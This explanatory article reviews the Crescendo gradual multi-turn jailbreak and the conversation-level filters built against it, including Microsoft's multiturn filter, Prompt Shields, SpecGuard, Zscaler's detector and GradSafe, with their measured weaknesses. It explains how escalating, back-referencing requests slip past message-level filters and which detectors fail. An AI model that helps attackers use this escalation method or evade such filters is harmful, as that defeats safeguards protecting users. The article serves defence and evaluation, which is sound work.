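# Filtering whole conversations to stop gradual jailbreaks such as Crescendo

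## Crescendo and Microsoft's multiturn prompt filter

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. Each time the user sends a message, the chat software gives the model the conversation so far, including the new message, and the model writes the next reply. Each message, from the user or the model, is called a turn.

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making drugs or weapons. Many also add filters, which are separate classifiers that check the model's input, output, or both. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that these safeguards are meant to prevent.

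A message-level filter judges each message on its own, while a conversation-level filter also takes earlier turns into account. Message-level filters can work well against single-message jailbreaks, because these often contain recognisable wording, and a developer who has found one can update the filter to block it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a jailbreak in which no single message has to look suspicious.

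### How often Crescendo worked

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named the attack Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It starts with harmless questions on a topic related to the forbidden one and escalates gradually, building on the model's replies. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small favour makes a person more likely to agree to a large one. Before publishing, they reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their employer, Microsoft, and one of these companies worked with them to improve its filters.

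The researchers automated the attack to measure it, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the user's side of the conversation. They took 50 harmful tasks from AdvBench, a standard test collection, and ran ten independent conversations on each, with at most ten rounds per conversation. Other instances of GPT-4 judged whether the replies fulfilled the task, and the researchers checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Google's Gemini Pro. The next-best method succeeded on 43 against GPT-4. Both target models are long out of date, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

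They also depend on the ten tries. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content, averaged 82.6% on Gemini Pro and 56.2% on GPT-4, so a single conversation with GPT-4 failed almost half the time.

The gap between those two ways of counting matters for any filter. Suppose a filter halved the success rate of a single attempt on GPT-4, from about 56% to 28%. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a user with ten tries would still succeed at least once about 96% of the time, only slightly less often than without the filter. Neither assumption holds exactly, but the general point still holds.

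### Why the existing filters missed it

Microsoft described its response to Crescendo in a security blog post the same month and gave two reasons why its defences had failed at first. First, no individual prompt is a threat and keywords do not give the user away, so the pattern becomes clear only when the messages are read together. Second, each request builds closely on what the model has already written and adds only a little, which removes many of the signals that would ordinarily mark an attack.

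In a small experiment in the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues tried to get Llama-2 70b, an open model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the model's reply would open with agreement. Estimated compliance was 99.9% at the end of a three-step conversation, but 17.3% without the opening step. It fell below 1% when the last request named the word instead of referring back to it. The model therefore almost always refused the wording that a keyword filter could have caught, and the attack worked best when the user's message contained the least evidence of it.

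Later evidence from inside a model supports the second reason. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and a version that other researchers had hardened with a method called circuit breakers. This method retrains a model to change its internal activity on harmful text, which interrupts the output. Its inventors had reported that unseen single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model, not far below the 64.2% against the ordinary one.

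To find out why, the team carried out five successful attacks by hand and kept the final, harmful reply from each. They ran each reply through the models repeatedly, varying the number of preceding exchanges in the input, and recorded the internal activity on every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. A probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, labelled each token harmful or benign. The team had trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each with one prompt and one response, and the probes were right more than 99% of the time on unseen examples of that kind.

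The probes labelled fewer of the reply's tokens harmful when more of the conversation came before it, even though the reply was identical every time. The sharpest drop usually came when the team added just one earlier exchange to the final one. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose in all five cases.

Two further tests cast doubt on the idea that the model follows its earlier replies because it wrote them. Bullwinkel and colleagues put each conversation into one long user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's, and the probes' labels hardly changed. They also blocked the influence of the earlier replies on the final one. This raised the harmful share in some conversations but made little difference in others, where the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of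 the influence. Context seems to matter much more than who wrote it. Microsoft's second reason holds up if it means that a harmless-looking history makes the next step look harmless too.

The evidence comes from only five attacks, all successful, on one model with eight billion parameters and its hardened version. The probes were also trained only on single exchanges, so their scores may have fallen partly because long conversations differ from the training examples in ways unrelated to harm. The authors acknowledge this limitation.

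This second possibility is a concern for anyone building a filter. The parallel is loose, because an ordinary filter takes only text as input and has no access to the model's internal activity. But a detector trained only on single messages could err in the same direction, giving lower scores as the conversation gets longer. Microsoft reported the opposite with its own detectors.

### The three added layers

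Before Crescendo, Microsoft defended against malicious prompts mainly with a standard filter that rejected inputs with harmful intent and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that told the model how to behave. In the April 2024 post, Microsoft described three more layers of defense.

Of Microsoft's defenses, the multiturn prompt filter is closest to a conversation-level filter as defined above. Microsoft adapted its input filters to look at "the entire pattern of the prior conversation" as well as the latest interaction. A second layer, the "AI Watchdog", is a separate AI system that Microsoft trained on examples of attacks. Because it is separate, instructions that sway the main model should not sway it. The remaining layer is further research into how models process requests and go wrong, which Microsoft hoped would help against social-engineering attacks more widely.

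The multiturn prompt filter and the Watchdog are different tools, and the difference matters for what a customer can buy. Microsoft gives Azure AI Content Safety, the moderation service it sells to developers, as an example of the Watchdog, but does not link that service to the multiturn prompt filter. It also mentions software updates behind its own AI products, including the Copilot assistants, without specifying which of the layers they contain. The trade press at the time also distinguished the two tools. SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method* describes the Watchdog as checking both inputs and outputs, and the multiturn filter as a further tool that Microsoft uses with it.

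Microsoft's central claim is that its multiturn filter, which passes the longer conversation to its existing detectors of malicious intent, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo" without any improvement to the detectors. That would be very convenient for developers, who could keep their existing classifiers and just send them more text.

The post doesn't include any data to check this claim. Microsoft gives no success rate before or after the change and does not describe the conversations it tested. It also omits the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that a filter flags. That rate matters because a detector that flags everything would reduce the efficacy of Crescendo to zero. It is also unclear whether "efficacy" refers to single attempts or repeated ones, which the arithmetic above shows can give very different results. In the same post, Microsoft does give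 figures for a different defence, Spotlighting, which protects models against instructions hidden in documents. Spotlighting cut the success rate of those attacks from more than 20% to below what Microsoft could detect.

The claim may still be true. Microsoft discovered the attack and could test the filter against it, and the mechanism is plausible because the longer input contains evidence that a single message lacks. But without a measured effect, the claim is best treated as a hypothesis, which other researchers have since tested on recorded conversations.

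### "Other than output filters"

Fifteen months later, two of Crescendo's inventors gave a much bleaker account. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo*, an article for the computing association USENIX, that to the best of their knowledge there were no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks "other than output filters", and called the problem an open question. Russinovich was chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure and Salem was a researcher in Microsoft's security response centre, so they almost certainly knew what their company had announced.

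The sentence follows test results for two published defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Both wrap every user message in text that reminds the model to behave ethically. They lowered Crescendo's success on some of the harder tasks but had almost no effect on others. Neither Russinovich and Salem nor the original paper reports testing a filter that takes the conversation as input.

Their exception for output filters has some support in the paper's manual trials. Across ten tasks on Google's Gemini Pro chat service, the attack worked on the model every time, and a filter blocked the finished answer on only two. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the attack through a programming interface without the filter. Output filtering is simpler than input filtering here because the final answer contains the forbidden content, even if the request that produced it looks innocent.

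The two statements can both be true if the April 2024 claim describes a partial reduction. A filter might stop many Crescendo conversations but still let through enough that its makers would not call it a defence, particularly against a user who tries again. The Watchdog does not contradict either statement, since it also checks what the model writes and so falls at least partly under the exception. It is also possible that Russinovich and Salem meant only defences from the research literature, which would exclude an unpublished company filter.

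That last reading is a little strained. The authors made an exception for output filters and could as easily have made one for input filters that cover the whole conversation. Their original paper listed both input and output filters as ways to reduce the problem, though it warned that such filters would struggle with misinformation and simple character substitutions. The more natural conclusion is that in July 2025 they did not regard the multiturn prompt filter as a solution. Microsoft published no figures in 2024, so nobody outside the company can tell how far short the filter fell.

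### What Azure's documentation covers

Microsoft's commercial product for detecting jailbreaks is Prompt Shields, a feature of Azure AI Content Safety that entered preview in March 2024. When Microsoft announced its general availability, the company said it would protect against direct attacks by users and indirect attacks hidden in documents, but did not mention Crescendo or multi-turn attacks.

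The documentation has kept to that scope. As of June 2026, Microsoft listed four kinds of user attack that Prompt Shields recognises in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications:

- attempts to change the system's rules, for instance by telling the model to ignore its instructions
- a made-up conversation inside a single message, meant to confuse the model
- role-play, in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona without restrictions
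- encoding, in which the user disguises text with ciphers or similar transformations

Gradual escalation is not among the four categories. The list dates back at least to the preview period, when Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation had the same four; a sample request in that documentation carries a version date of February 2024. Attacks in all four categories leave a visible trace in a message, which Crescendo avoids. Because the list omits gradual escalation, Microsoft has not promised its customers that the detector will catch it, though the detector may still do so. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page for the standalone service, from May 2026, warns that the feature may miss some attacks and flag some legitimate prompts.

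In a post about Skeleton Key, a multi-step jailbreak, Microsoft reported using Prompt Shields to detect and block the attack in the models it manages on Azure. Skeleton Key uses its steps to make a model ignore its guardrails, which fits the first category on the list. A detector could catch such an attempt from one revealing message, so Microsoft's report is weak evidence that Prompt Shields can stop Crescendo.

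Whether Prompt Shields considers earlier turns depends partly on how a developer uses it. Developers can call the standalone service directly with a request that contains one string for the user's prompt and a list of documents, according to Microsoft's quickstart guide as of May 2026. The request has no field for conversation history, so the service filters individual messages unless the developer pastes earlier turns into the prompt string. The guide does not suggest doing this, and the result might well resemble the made-up conversations that the detector is supposed to flag.

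The version that Microsoft builds into its hosted models is harder to classify because the newest documentation does not establish whether it takes in earlier turns. The application sends the model a list of messages, which normally includes the history, and the filter checks the "user input" before the model replies. In its overview of Foundry's guardrails, as of June 2026, Microsoft defines user input as the prompt sent to a model or agent, which could mean the latest message or the whole list. The sample request on the Foundry page for Prompt Shields does not resolve the ambiguity because it contains only one message.

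The best hint that Microsoft's built-in filter checks more than the latest message is a complaint on the company's support forum. Gavranović (2025), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described an assistant for scheduling reports that sometimes failed during ordinary use. A user would switch on a daily report, switch it off, and then ask for it on the tenth of each month, and the jailbreak filter would block that last request. At other times the same words went through. A moderator working for Microsoft replied that earlier content in the request, including the conversation history, could lead the filter to flag the entire sequence. The moderator was listing likely causes and had not examined the request, and the application also added hidden instructions, so the history may not have caused the block. If it did, the extra context led the filter to block a harmless request.

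## Designing a filter that reads the whole conversation

In 2024, Microsoft took the simplest approach and gave its existing detectors more of the conversation to read. Researchers have since published filters designed for whole conversations, in enough detail to compare them. Their designers had to decide which turns the filter reads, how many it reads, how it combines the evidence, and how much evidence raises an alarm.

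Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), of the security company Zscaler, define the task in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* in a way that fits most of these designs. The score after turn *t* is the probability that the conversation is an attack, given everything up to and including that turn:

score after turn *t* = Pr(attack | turns 1 to *t*)

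The filter raises an alarm at the first turn where the score reaches the threshold. A real filter can only estimate this probability, and several of the filters below use a score that isn't a probability.

### Which turns to read

Reading only the user's turns takes the least compute. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, argues that hostile intent appears mostly in the user's messages, while the model's replies add many tokens but little information about safety. The detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also leaves the model's replies out of the history it reads.

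Skipping the replies is risky against Crescendo, because its requests can refer back to earlier text instead of naming what they want, as in the swear-word experiment. The filter may then see the reference without the text it refers to. Kim acknowledges a related problem, which is that the replies can show that the model has begun to comply.

A filter that reads the model's replies can check each one before or after the user sees it. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a reply could help the user do harm later. It sends the reply first and uses the judgement to raise the score of the user's next message. This avoids a delay, but the reply that caused concern has already reached the user. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds each reply back until its filter has checked it. That makes SpecGuard partly an output filter, the one exception that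 Russinovich and Salem allowed.

### How many turns to read

Checking a fixed window, such as the last five turns, keeps the compute needed for each check predictable. But an attacker can spread the steps over more turns than the window holds, as Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext*. Reading the whole conversation closes that gap, though each check takes more compute as the conversation grows, and detection may not improve. The four guard models tested in *DeepContext* did no better with the full conversation than with the last five turns.

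Their own filter keeps a running summary instead of using a window. It encodes each new message separately, then updates a fixed-size list of numbers that represents the conversation so far, so the computation per message stays about the same however long the conversation gets. The final classifier also receives the newest message directly, so that a long harmless history can't obscure a blatant request. The summary can still lose early evidence, because each update may overwrite part of it.

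### Adding up the scores of single messages

A developer who already has a message-level filter might prefer to keep it and add up its scores. Suppose the filter scores a user's five messages 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags none of them.

A running score can catch the pattern. After each message, the filter multiplies the old running score by 0.8 and adds the new message's score. The result passes a threshold of 0.9 at turn 5 (counting only the user's turns):

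| Turn | Message score | Running score | Excess over 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.5 |

Unfortunately, the running score of a harmless conversation that scores 0.2 on every turn also passes 0.9, at turn 11. With these settings, the running score approaches five times the typical message score, so any conversation whose messages keep scoring above 0.18 will eventually trigger the alarm.

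The filter can fix this by subtracting 0.2, the score of an ordinary harmless message, before adding each new score, and never letting the total fall below zero (last column of the table). The harmless conversation then stays at zero however long it runs, while the attack reaches 0.5 at turn 5. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to scores computed from a language model's internal activity. Removing it raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but also raised recall, the share of attacks flagged, from 88.7% to 93.8%. CUSUM therefore reduced false positives partly by making the filter less likely to flag any conversation, including attacks.

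Subtracting a baseline doesn't help when harmless users talk about sensitive subjects. A nurse asking about overdoses might score 0.3 on every turn. The total would then grow by 0.1 each turn and reach 0.5 at turn 5, the same as the attack's total.

Averaging the message scores keeps the total from growing with the length of the conversation. However, *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that a weighted average can never exceed the highest single score, so it can't catch an attack whose messages all stay below the threshold. With Corll's weights, which count the last message twice as much as the first, the invented attack averages only 0.31.

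Corll's alternative starts from the highest message score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of messages with any sign of attack. It also adds bonuses for several kinds of suspicious wording, for rising scores and for repeated requests. Even without the bonuses, the invented attack would score 0.85, above Corll's threshold of 0.7, while the harmless conversation would stay at 0.65 however long it lasted.

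All of this assumes that the individual messages look at least slightly suspicious. Corll's filter scores messages by matching fixed phrase patterns, and it caught none of the gradual attacks in the SafeMTData collection. The patterns matched nothing, so every message scored zero, and no formula for combining the scores could have flagged the conversations. Corll considers such attacks outside its scope because the filter is meant to catch users who try to override the model's instructions.

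Ma and colleagues combine a score for the current message with a separate judgement of the history. They rate the message from 1 to 5 and add points if the history or the previous reply looked suspicious. These extra points shrink as the message's own rating rises, reaching zero at 5. They also add a penalty when the total has not fallen over three exchanges in a row. A flat score also meets this condition, so the penalty can apply to harmless conversations that aren't escalating.

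### Shortening the conversation for a guard model

A developer can give the whole conversation to a guard model instead of adding up individual scores. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. It can connect a request with what came before, but it has to process a long text after every message.

Kim's Defensive M2S shortens the conversation before the filter reads it. It drops the model's replies and turns the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python-like code. Kim trained guard models on 779 conversations in these formats and tested them on SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. The lists cut the input by about 94%, from more than 3,000 tokens per conversation to about 175.

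Switching from full conversations to bulleted lists raised the recall of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard from 54.9% to 93.8%, but cut that of Meta's LlamaGuard from 75.1% to 24.1%. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model also did better with full conversations, reaching 99.0% recall, compared with 87.8% for its best list format.

The Qwen3Guard result looks fragile. Its recall was only 33.6% with numbered instead of bulleted lists, although both contain the same messages. The figure for full conversations is also odd because it was 54.9% in all three training runs, while the other models' results varied. Training may have had little effect on that version of the model, in which case the comparison overstates how well lists work relative to full conversations.

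Kim reports no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so a model could score well there by flagging almost everything. In a smaller test that did include harmless conversations, LlamaGuard with bulleted lists caught 98.0% of attacks and flagged only 1.1% of harmless conversations. The same model and format caught less than a quarter of the attacks in SafeDialBench, so success on one collection is a poor guide to performance on another. Compression saves money, but these results don't show that it preserves the evidence a filter needs.

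### Checking rules about the order of events

SpecGuard replaces the guard model with explicit rules. For each exchange (a user's message and the model's reply), it records which of 15 conditions are true, such as whether the user has stated a harmful objective, whether the user is asking the model to continue, and whether the reply contains procedural detail. It checks these conditions with word lists and text patterns rather than a trained classifier.

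It then checks ten rules, four covering a single exchange and six covering two consecutive exchanges. One of the six fires if the user states a harmful objective and, in the next exchange, asks the model to continue and gets a specific, substantive answer. To cover longer gaps, one of the facts records that an earlier turn established the objective. Every rule requires evidence from the reply, so a user's request alone can't trigger an alarm, and most rules don't fire if the model refuses. Each alarm lists the rule, turns and wording that triggered it, which makes mistakes much easier to investigate than a score alone would.

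On the English part of SafeDialBench, SpecGuard caught 96.9% of the conversations in which the model gave a harmful reply. It also flagged 10.7% of the others, which is a lot for a chat service. It did better on the Chinese part, where it caught 98.4% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the others. The four guard models that Li and colleagues tested for comparison each caught less than half of the English attacks. But those models judged each exchange separately, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with the whole conversation.

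A more informative test compared SpecGuard with and without its six cross-exchange rules. On the English conversations, adding these rules caught 172 more of the 2,005 attacks and caused only 14 more false alarms, so they are worthwhile. The other four rules caught about 88% of the attacks without them, though at least one of the four uses remembered context. Many of those attacks could apparently be detected within a single exchange by a filter that read the reply.

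This helps explain why SpecGuard caught 90.7% of the attacks in SafeMTData while Corll's filter caught none, even though both rely on fixed text patterns. Corll's patterns look for manipulative phrases in the messages sent to the model, such as claims that an administrator has given permission. SpecGuard's patterns also cover harmful subjects, and they search the model's replies, where the signs of a successful attack are clearest.

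### Encoding each turn, then comparing the turns

The Zscaler detector learns from examples how turns relate to each other, without processing the conversation as one long text. It works in four steps:

1. It keeps the most recent 24 turns, cuts each to 256 tokens and marks who wrote it.
2. A small language model, the encoder, processes each turn separately. It produces a numerical summary of the turn and a representation of every token in it.
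3. A second network compares the summaries with one another, using their order and their authors. It also looks back at the individual tokens, in case a summary has lost an important phrase.
4. The network combines the results, giving some turns more weight than others, and converts them into a probability that the conversation is an attack.

The detector uses two stages to reduce computation. Language models of this type use attention, a mechanism that compares every token with every other token. Joining 24 turns of 256 tokens each would produce a text of 6,144 tokens, with about 37.7 million token pairs per layer. Encoding the turns separately reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. Comparing the summaries with one another and with the tokens adds only about 154,000 pairs per layer of the second network. Total computation falls by less than these figures suggest, because attention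 is only part of it and much of the rest depends on the number of tokens, which stays the same.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks. They compared it with reduced versions of itself and with general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, then the flagship of Anthropic's Opus line:

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
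|---|---|---|
| Full Zscaler detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without looking back at tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Without comparing summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averaging the summaries instead | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns joined | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Comparing the turns accounts for most of the gain in recall, and looking back at the tokens nearly halves the false alarms. These results are good evidence for the design because the reduced versions use the same encoder.

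The averaging version nevertheless has a surprisingly high AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. Its AUC is 0.960, against 0.987 for the full detector. Averaging discards the order of the turns, so much of this benchmark doesn't require a filter to recognise escalation. In 729 of the attacks, for example, a single adversarial message appears in an otherwise harmless conversation, which is easier to detect than Crescendo.

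The comparison with joined text is weak because the baseline received only four turns and used a general-purpose model instead of one trained for the task. To test whether separate encoding loses accuracy, Hu and colleagues would have had to train a similar detector on the full joined text. The comparison with Claude is also weak because the Zscaler detector had trained on several of the kinds of attack used in the test, and on harmless conversations from four of the test's collections. The researchers removed overlapping conversations, but a detector can still benefit from having trained on text in the same style.

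The paper also lists 3,211 of the 5,856 attacks (55%) as synthetic, and these may be more uniform than attacks by real users. Most importantly, no attacker adapted to the filter, because every conversation was a fixed recording. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, although Ma and colleagues have tested their own filter during live attacks. The detector's 92.1% recall is therefore promising for known kinds of attack, but it is probably higher than it would be against people trying to evade the filter.

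### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless conversations. The best setting depends on what happens after an alarm. Ma and colleagues use two thresholds. The model answers normally below the first, answers under extra safety constraints between them, and refuses above the second. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation. This stops an attacker from rephrasing and trying again in the same chat, but it also means that one false alarm ends a harmless conversation. This would have happened to the report-scheduling assistant discussed on Microsoft's forum if it had used this policy.

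Small changes in settings can have large effects. When Corll raised the maximum addition for persistent signs of attack from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, with hardly any more false alarms. Many test attacks matched a pattern worth 0.3 in every message, so the change raised their score from 0.675 to 0.7, exactly the threshold. So many reached the threshold together because Corll had assembled the conversations from a limited set of patterns. Real attacks would probably have more varied scores, and a threshold tuned to such a cluster might not suit them.

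A live filter checks the conversation after every message, and each check can raise a false alarm. Hu and colleagues measured their 2.8% false-positive rate with one decision per conversation, made after the last user turn. On the same conversations, a filter that raised an alarm the first time the score crossed the threshold would have a false-positive rate at least as high, because some harmless conversations might cross early and fall back later. Recall could rise for the same reason, but an alarm is only useful if it comes before the harmful reply. Hu and colleagues count a conversation as an attack if any reply contains harmful content and don't report when the alarms first fired, so their results don't show how many alarms would come in time. An operator would need to measure both false alarms and timing after each message before choosing a threshold.

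## Measuring detection and false alarms on recorded conversations

Testers usually measure a filter's recall and false-positive rate on stored conversations already labelled as attacks or as harmless. These tests are easy to run, and they compare filters fairly because every filter gets the same conversations. But the results depend heavily on which attacks and harmless conversations the tester picks. They also depend on whether "attack" means that a user tried to get forbidden content or actually got it.

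### Does the history help?

Microsoft claimed in 2024 that its existing detectors worked much better against Crescendo when given the earlier conversation. The closest public test is in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, where Qiu and Li gave one detector either the user's current message or all of the user's messages so far.

The JDPI detector converts a text into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map where similar texts lie close together. From labelled examples, it calculates several typical positions for harmful texts and several for harmless ones. A new text scores high if it lies closer to a harmful position than to a harmless one.

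The test replayed 568 attacks and 328 harmless conversations. A conversation counted as flagged if its score reached the threshold after any of the user's messages.

| Text given to JDPI | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | 6.3% (36) | 51.2% (168) |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% (24) | 22.0% (72) |

The history reduced both kinds of error, but mainly false alarms. The false-positive rate fell from 28.6% to zero among the 168 ordinary harmless conversations. The other 160 harmless conversations contained toxic words, and JDPI still flagged 45% of them, down from 75%. Users with a legitimate interest in a grim subject would therefore still have trouble with this filter.

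The result supports Microsoft's claim, but the test favoured checking the accumulated history over checking single messages in two ways. First, instead of Crescendo, it used attacks that replace harmful words with innocent ones using a code. These attacks spread the code and the request over several messages, so the request only makes sense when the messages are joined. Second, Qiu and Li chose the threshold using versions of the conversations with everything in one prompt. The accumulated history ends up looking much like such a prompt, while a single message does not.

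The reduction in false alarms is the more reliable of the two findings. Qiu and Li tested six versions of JDPI from successive stages of training. The earliest flagged everything with or without the history. The history reduced false alarms in all of the other five, but it reduced missed attacks in only three and increased them in two.

A conventional classifier using the same numerical representation of the text flagged every conversation in both settings, although it had flagged only 10.7% of the harmless ones when judging each as a single complete prompt. JDPI's false-positive rate also rose under replay, from 11.0% to 22.0%. A filter that checks after every message has more chances to raise a false alarm, so a threshold that works on finished text can fail badly on a conversation in progress. A developer who copies Microsoft's approach and sends an existing detector more text should expect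 to reset the threshold.

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with another detector, GradSafe, in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and, without changing the language model, calculates how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that reply more likely. These changes are called a gradient. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches the average for known harmful requests.

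The researchers applied GradSafe to windows of one or more user messages and gave each conversation the highest score of any window. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together, once. The main test used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, with a similar spread of lengths. This table shows the AUC for two models, along with results for Crescendo on one of them:

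| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

On Llama, adding context made detection of the human-written attacks steadily worse. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the real harmless conversations, GradSafe caught 50.8% of these attacks when it scored single messages and 32.0% when it scored the whole history.

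The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which the gradients of harmless messages pull the total away from the harmful direction. If a harmful message's gradient matches the reference exactly, it scores 1. Adding three harmless messages with equally large gradients, each at right angles to the reference and to the others, lowers the score to 1/√4, or 0.5. Real gradients don't combine this neatly, but the results for the longest conversations fit the explanation. Among those with at least seven user messages, the AUC was 0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for the full history. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar effect when their probes labelled less of a harmful reply as harmful after a longer conversation.

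Dilution may not be the whole explanation. The full history did best on Qwen, but every Qwen result was so close to guessing that the ranking means little. On Llama, the team tried to correct for dilution by subtracting the effect of the context, and detection got worse.

The JDPI and GradSafe results can be reconciled. JDPI was trained on coded attacks like those in the test, which make sense only when their parts are joined. GradSafe was built for single prompts, and many of the human-written attacks apparently contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself. Extra history can help a detector trained to use it, but it won't necessarily help an unmodified one. Microsoft's claim may be true of its own detectors but may not hold for other developers' detectors.

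### Successful Crescendo attacks

The Louisville team also ran an automated version of Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B on 200 harmful tasks. It succeeded on 149. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacking model's input grew too long, so the researchers left them out of their main results. The successful conversations averaged about three user messages.

GradSafe did no better than guessing when it scored single messages, and much worse than guessing when it was given more context. Its AUC on the full history was 0.316, so a successful Crescendo conversation usually scored lower than a real harmless one. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because GradSafe would then rank the human-written attacks below harmless conversations.

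Meta's Llama Guard 3 did even worse, with an AUC of 0.139 for single messages and 0.194 for the full history. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless conversations, it caught none of the 149 attacks.

Sheta and colleagues found that Crescendo's messages in the conversations they examined were neutral and formal. Real users get emotional, play roles and ask about sensitive subjects, so a filter that looks only at users' messages can rate them as more suspicious than a careful attacker.

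Neither detector received the model's replies, because the researchers wanted to test whether a filter could stop an attack before the model answered. But in Crescendo, the replies contain much of the evidence of an attack. The study is strong evidence against relying on the user's messages alone, as JDPI and Kim's compressed format do. It does not test filters that read both sides of the conversation, such as the Zscaler detector or SpecGuard. Llama Guard is also designed to check replies, but the study did not use it for that.

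### Synthetic and real conversations

The Louisville team first tested GradSafe with 183 harmless conversations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on topics such as cooking and travel. With three-message windows, the AUC was 0.98 for these and 0.76 for the real conversations from WildChat. The threshold was a bigger problem, because the one that worked best with the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones.

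Some of this gap comes from conversation length. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two user messages, and a longer conversation has more windows that could score highly. In a manual check, the researchers also found jailbreak attempts in some of the WildChat conversations but kept those conversations in the harmless group, so a few of the false alarms were probably correct. Both problems seem too small to justify a threshold that would block nine out of ten users.

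The JDPI results come from conversations in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), and ChatGPT-4o generated the goals for the harmless ones, so JDPI's false-positive rate on real conversations could be quite different from 22%.

Attacks can be unrealistic too. The main test in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) is CRA-Bench, a set of conversations generated from templates. Each conversation has eight user messages, and the attacks come with harmless counterparts on matching topics. Two small guard models given the full transcripts, including replies, did almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.992 for Qwen3Guard.

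The researchers then tried 750 attacks from another collection, CoSafe, and 222 real harmless conversations, all with three user messages. Llama Guard's AUC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. But the paper also reports a 100% false-positive rate for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall. With an AUC of 0.997, that rate could be at most a few per cent, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, report using GPT-4 to expand single harmful prompts into conversations, which they edited by hand only when GPT-4's safeguards got in the way. Mishra and colleagues are therefore mostly incorrect in describing the CoSafe attacks as human-written. Llama Guard's drop, like its uneven results in Kim's tests, shows that scores may not carry over from one collection to another, but it is weak evidence about attacks by people. CoSafe is still relevant to Crescendo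 because its final questions refer back to earlier messages instead of naming the harmful subject again.

Mishra and colleagues also tested CRA-Net, a small detector they had trained only on CRA-Bench. It ranked the new conversations fairly well, with an AUC of 0.919. But they had set its threshold to catch 90% of the synthetic attacks, and at that threshold it caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations. CRA-Net therefore flagged far too little at the threshold set on synthetic data, whereas GradSafe had flagged far too much. AUC doesn't measure either problem because it doesn't depend on the chosen threshold.

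The obvious remedy is to set the threshold on real harmless conversations. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends this for detectors that use a model's internal activity. It also recommends reporting recall separately for each type of attack at a strict limit on false positives. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold this way for a variant of CRA-Net and reported 100% recall on the synthetic attacks while flagging at most 1% of real conversations. But they also report 90% recall for the same detector at a slightly lower threshold. Raising a threshold cannot increase recall, so the 100% figure is unreliable.

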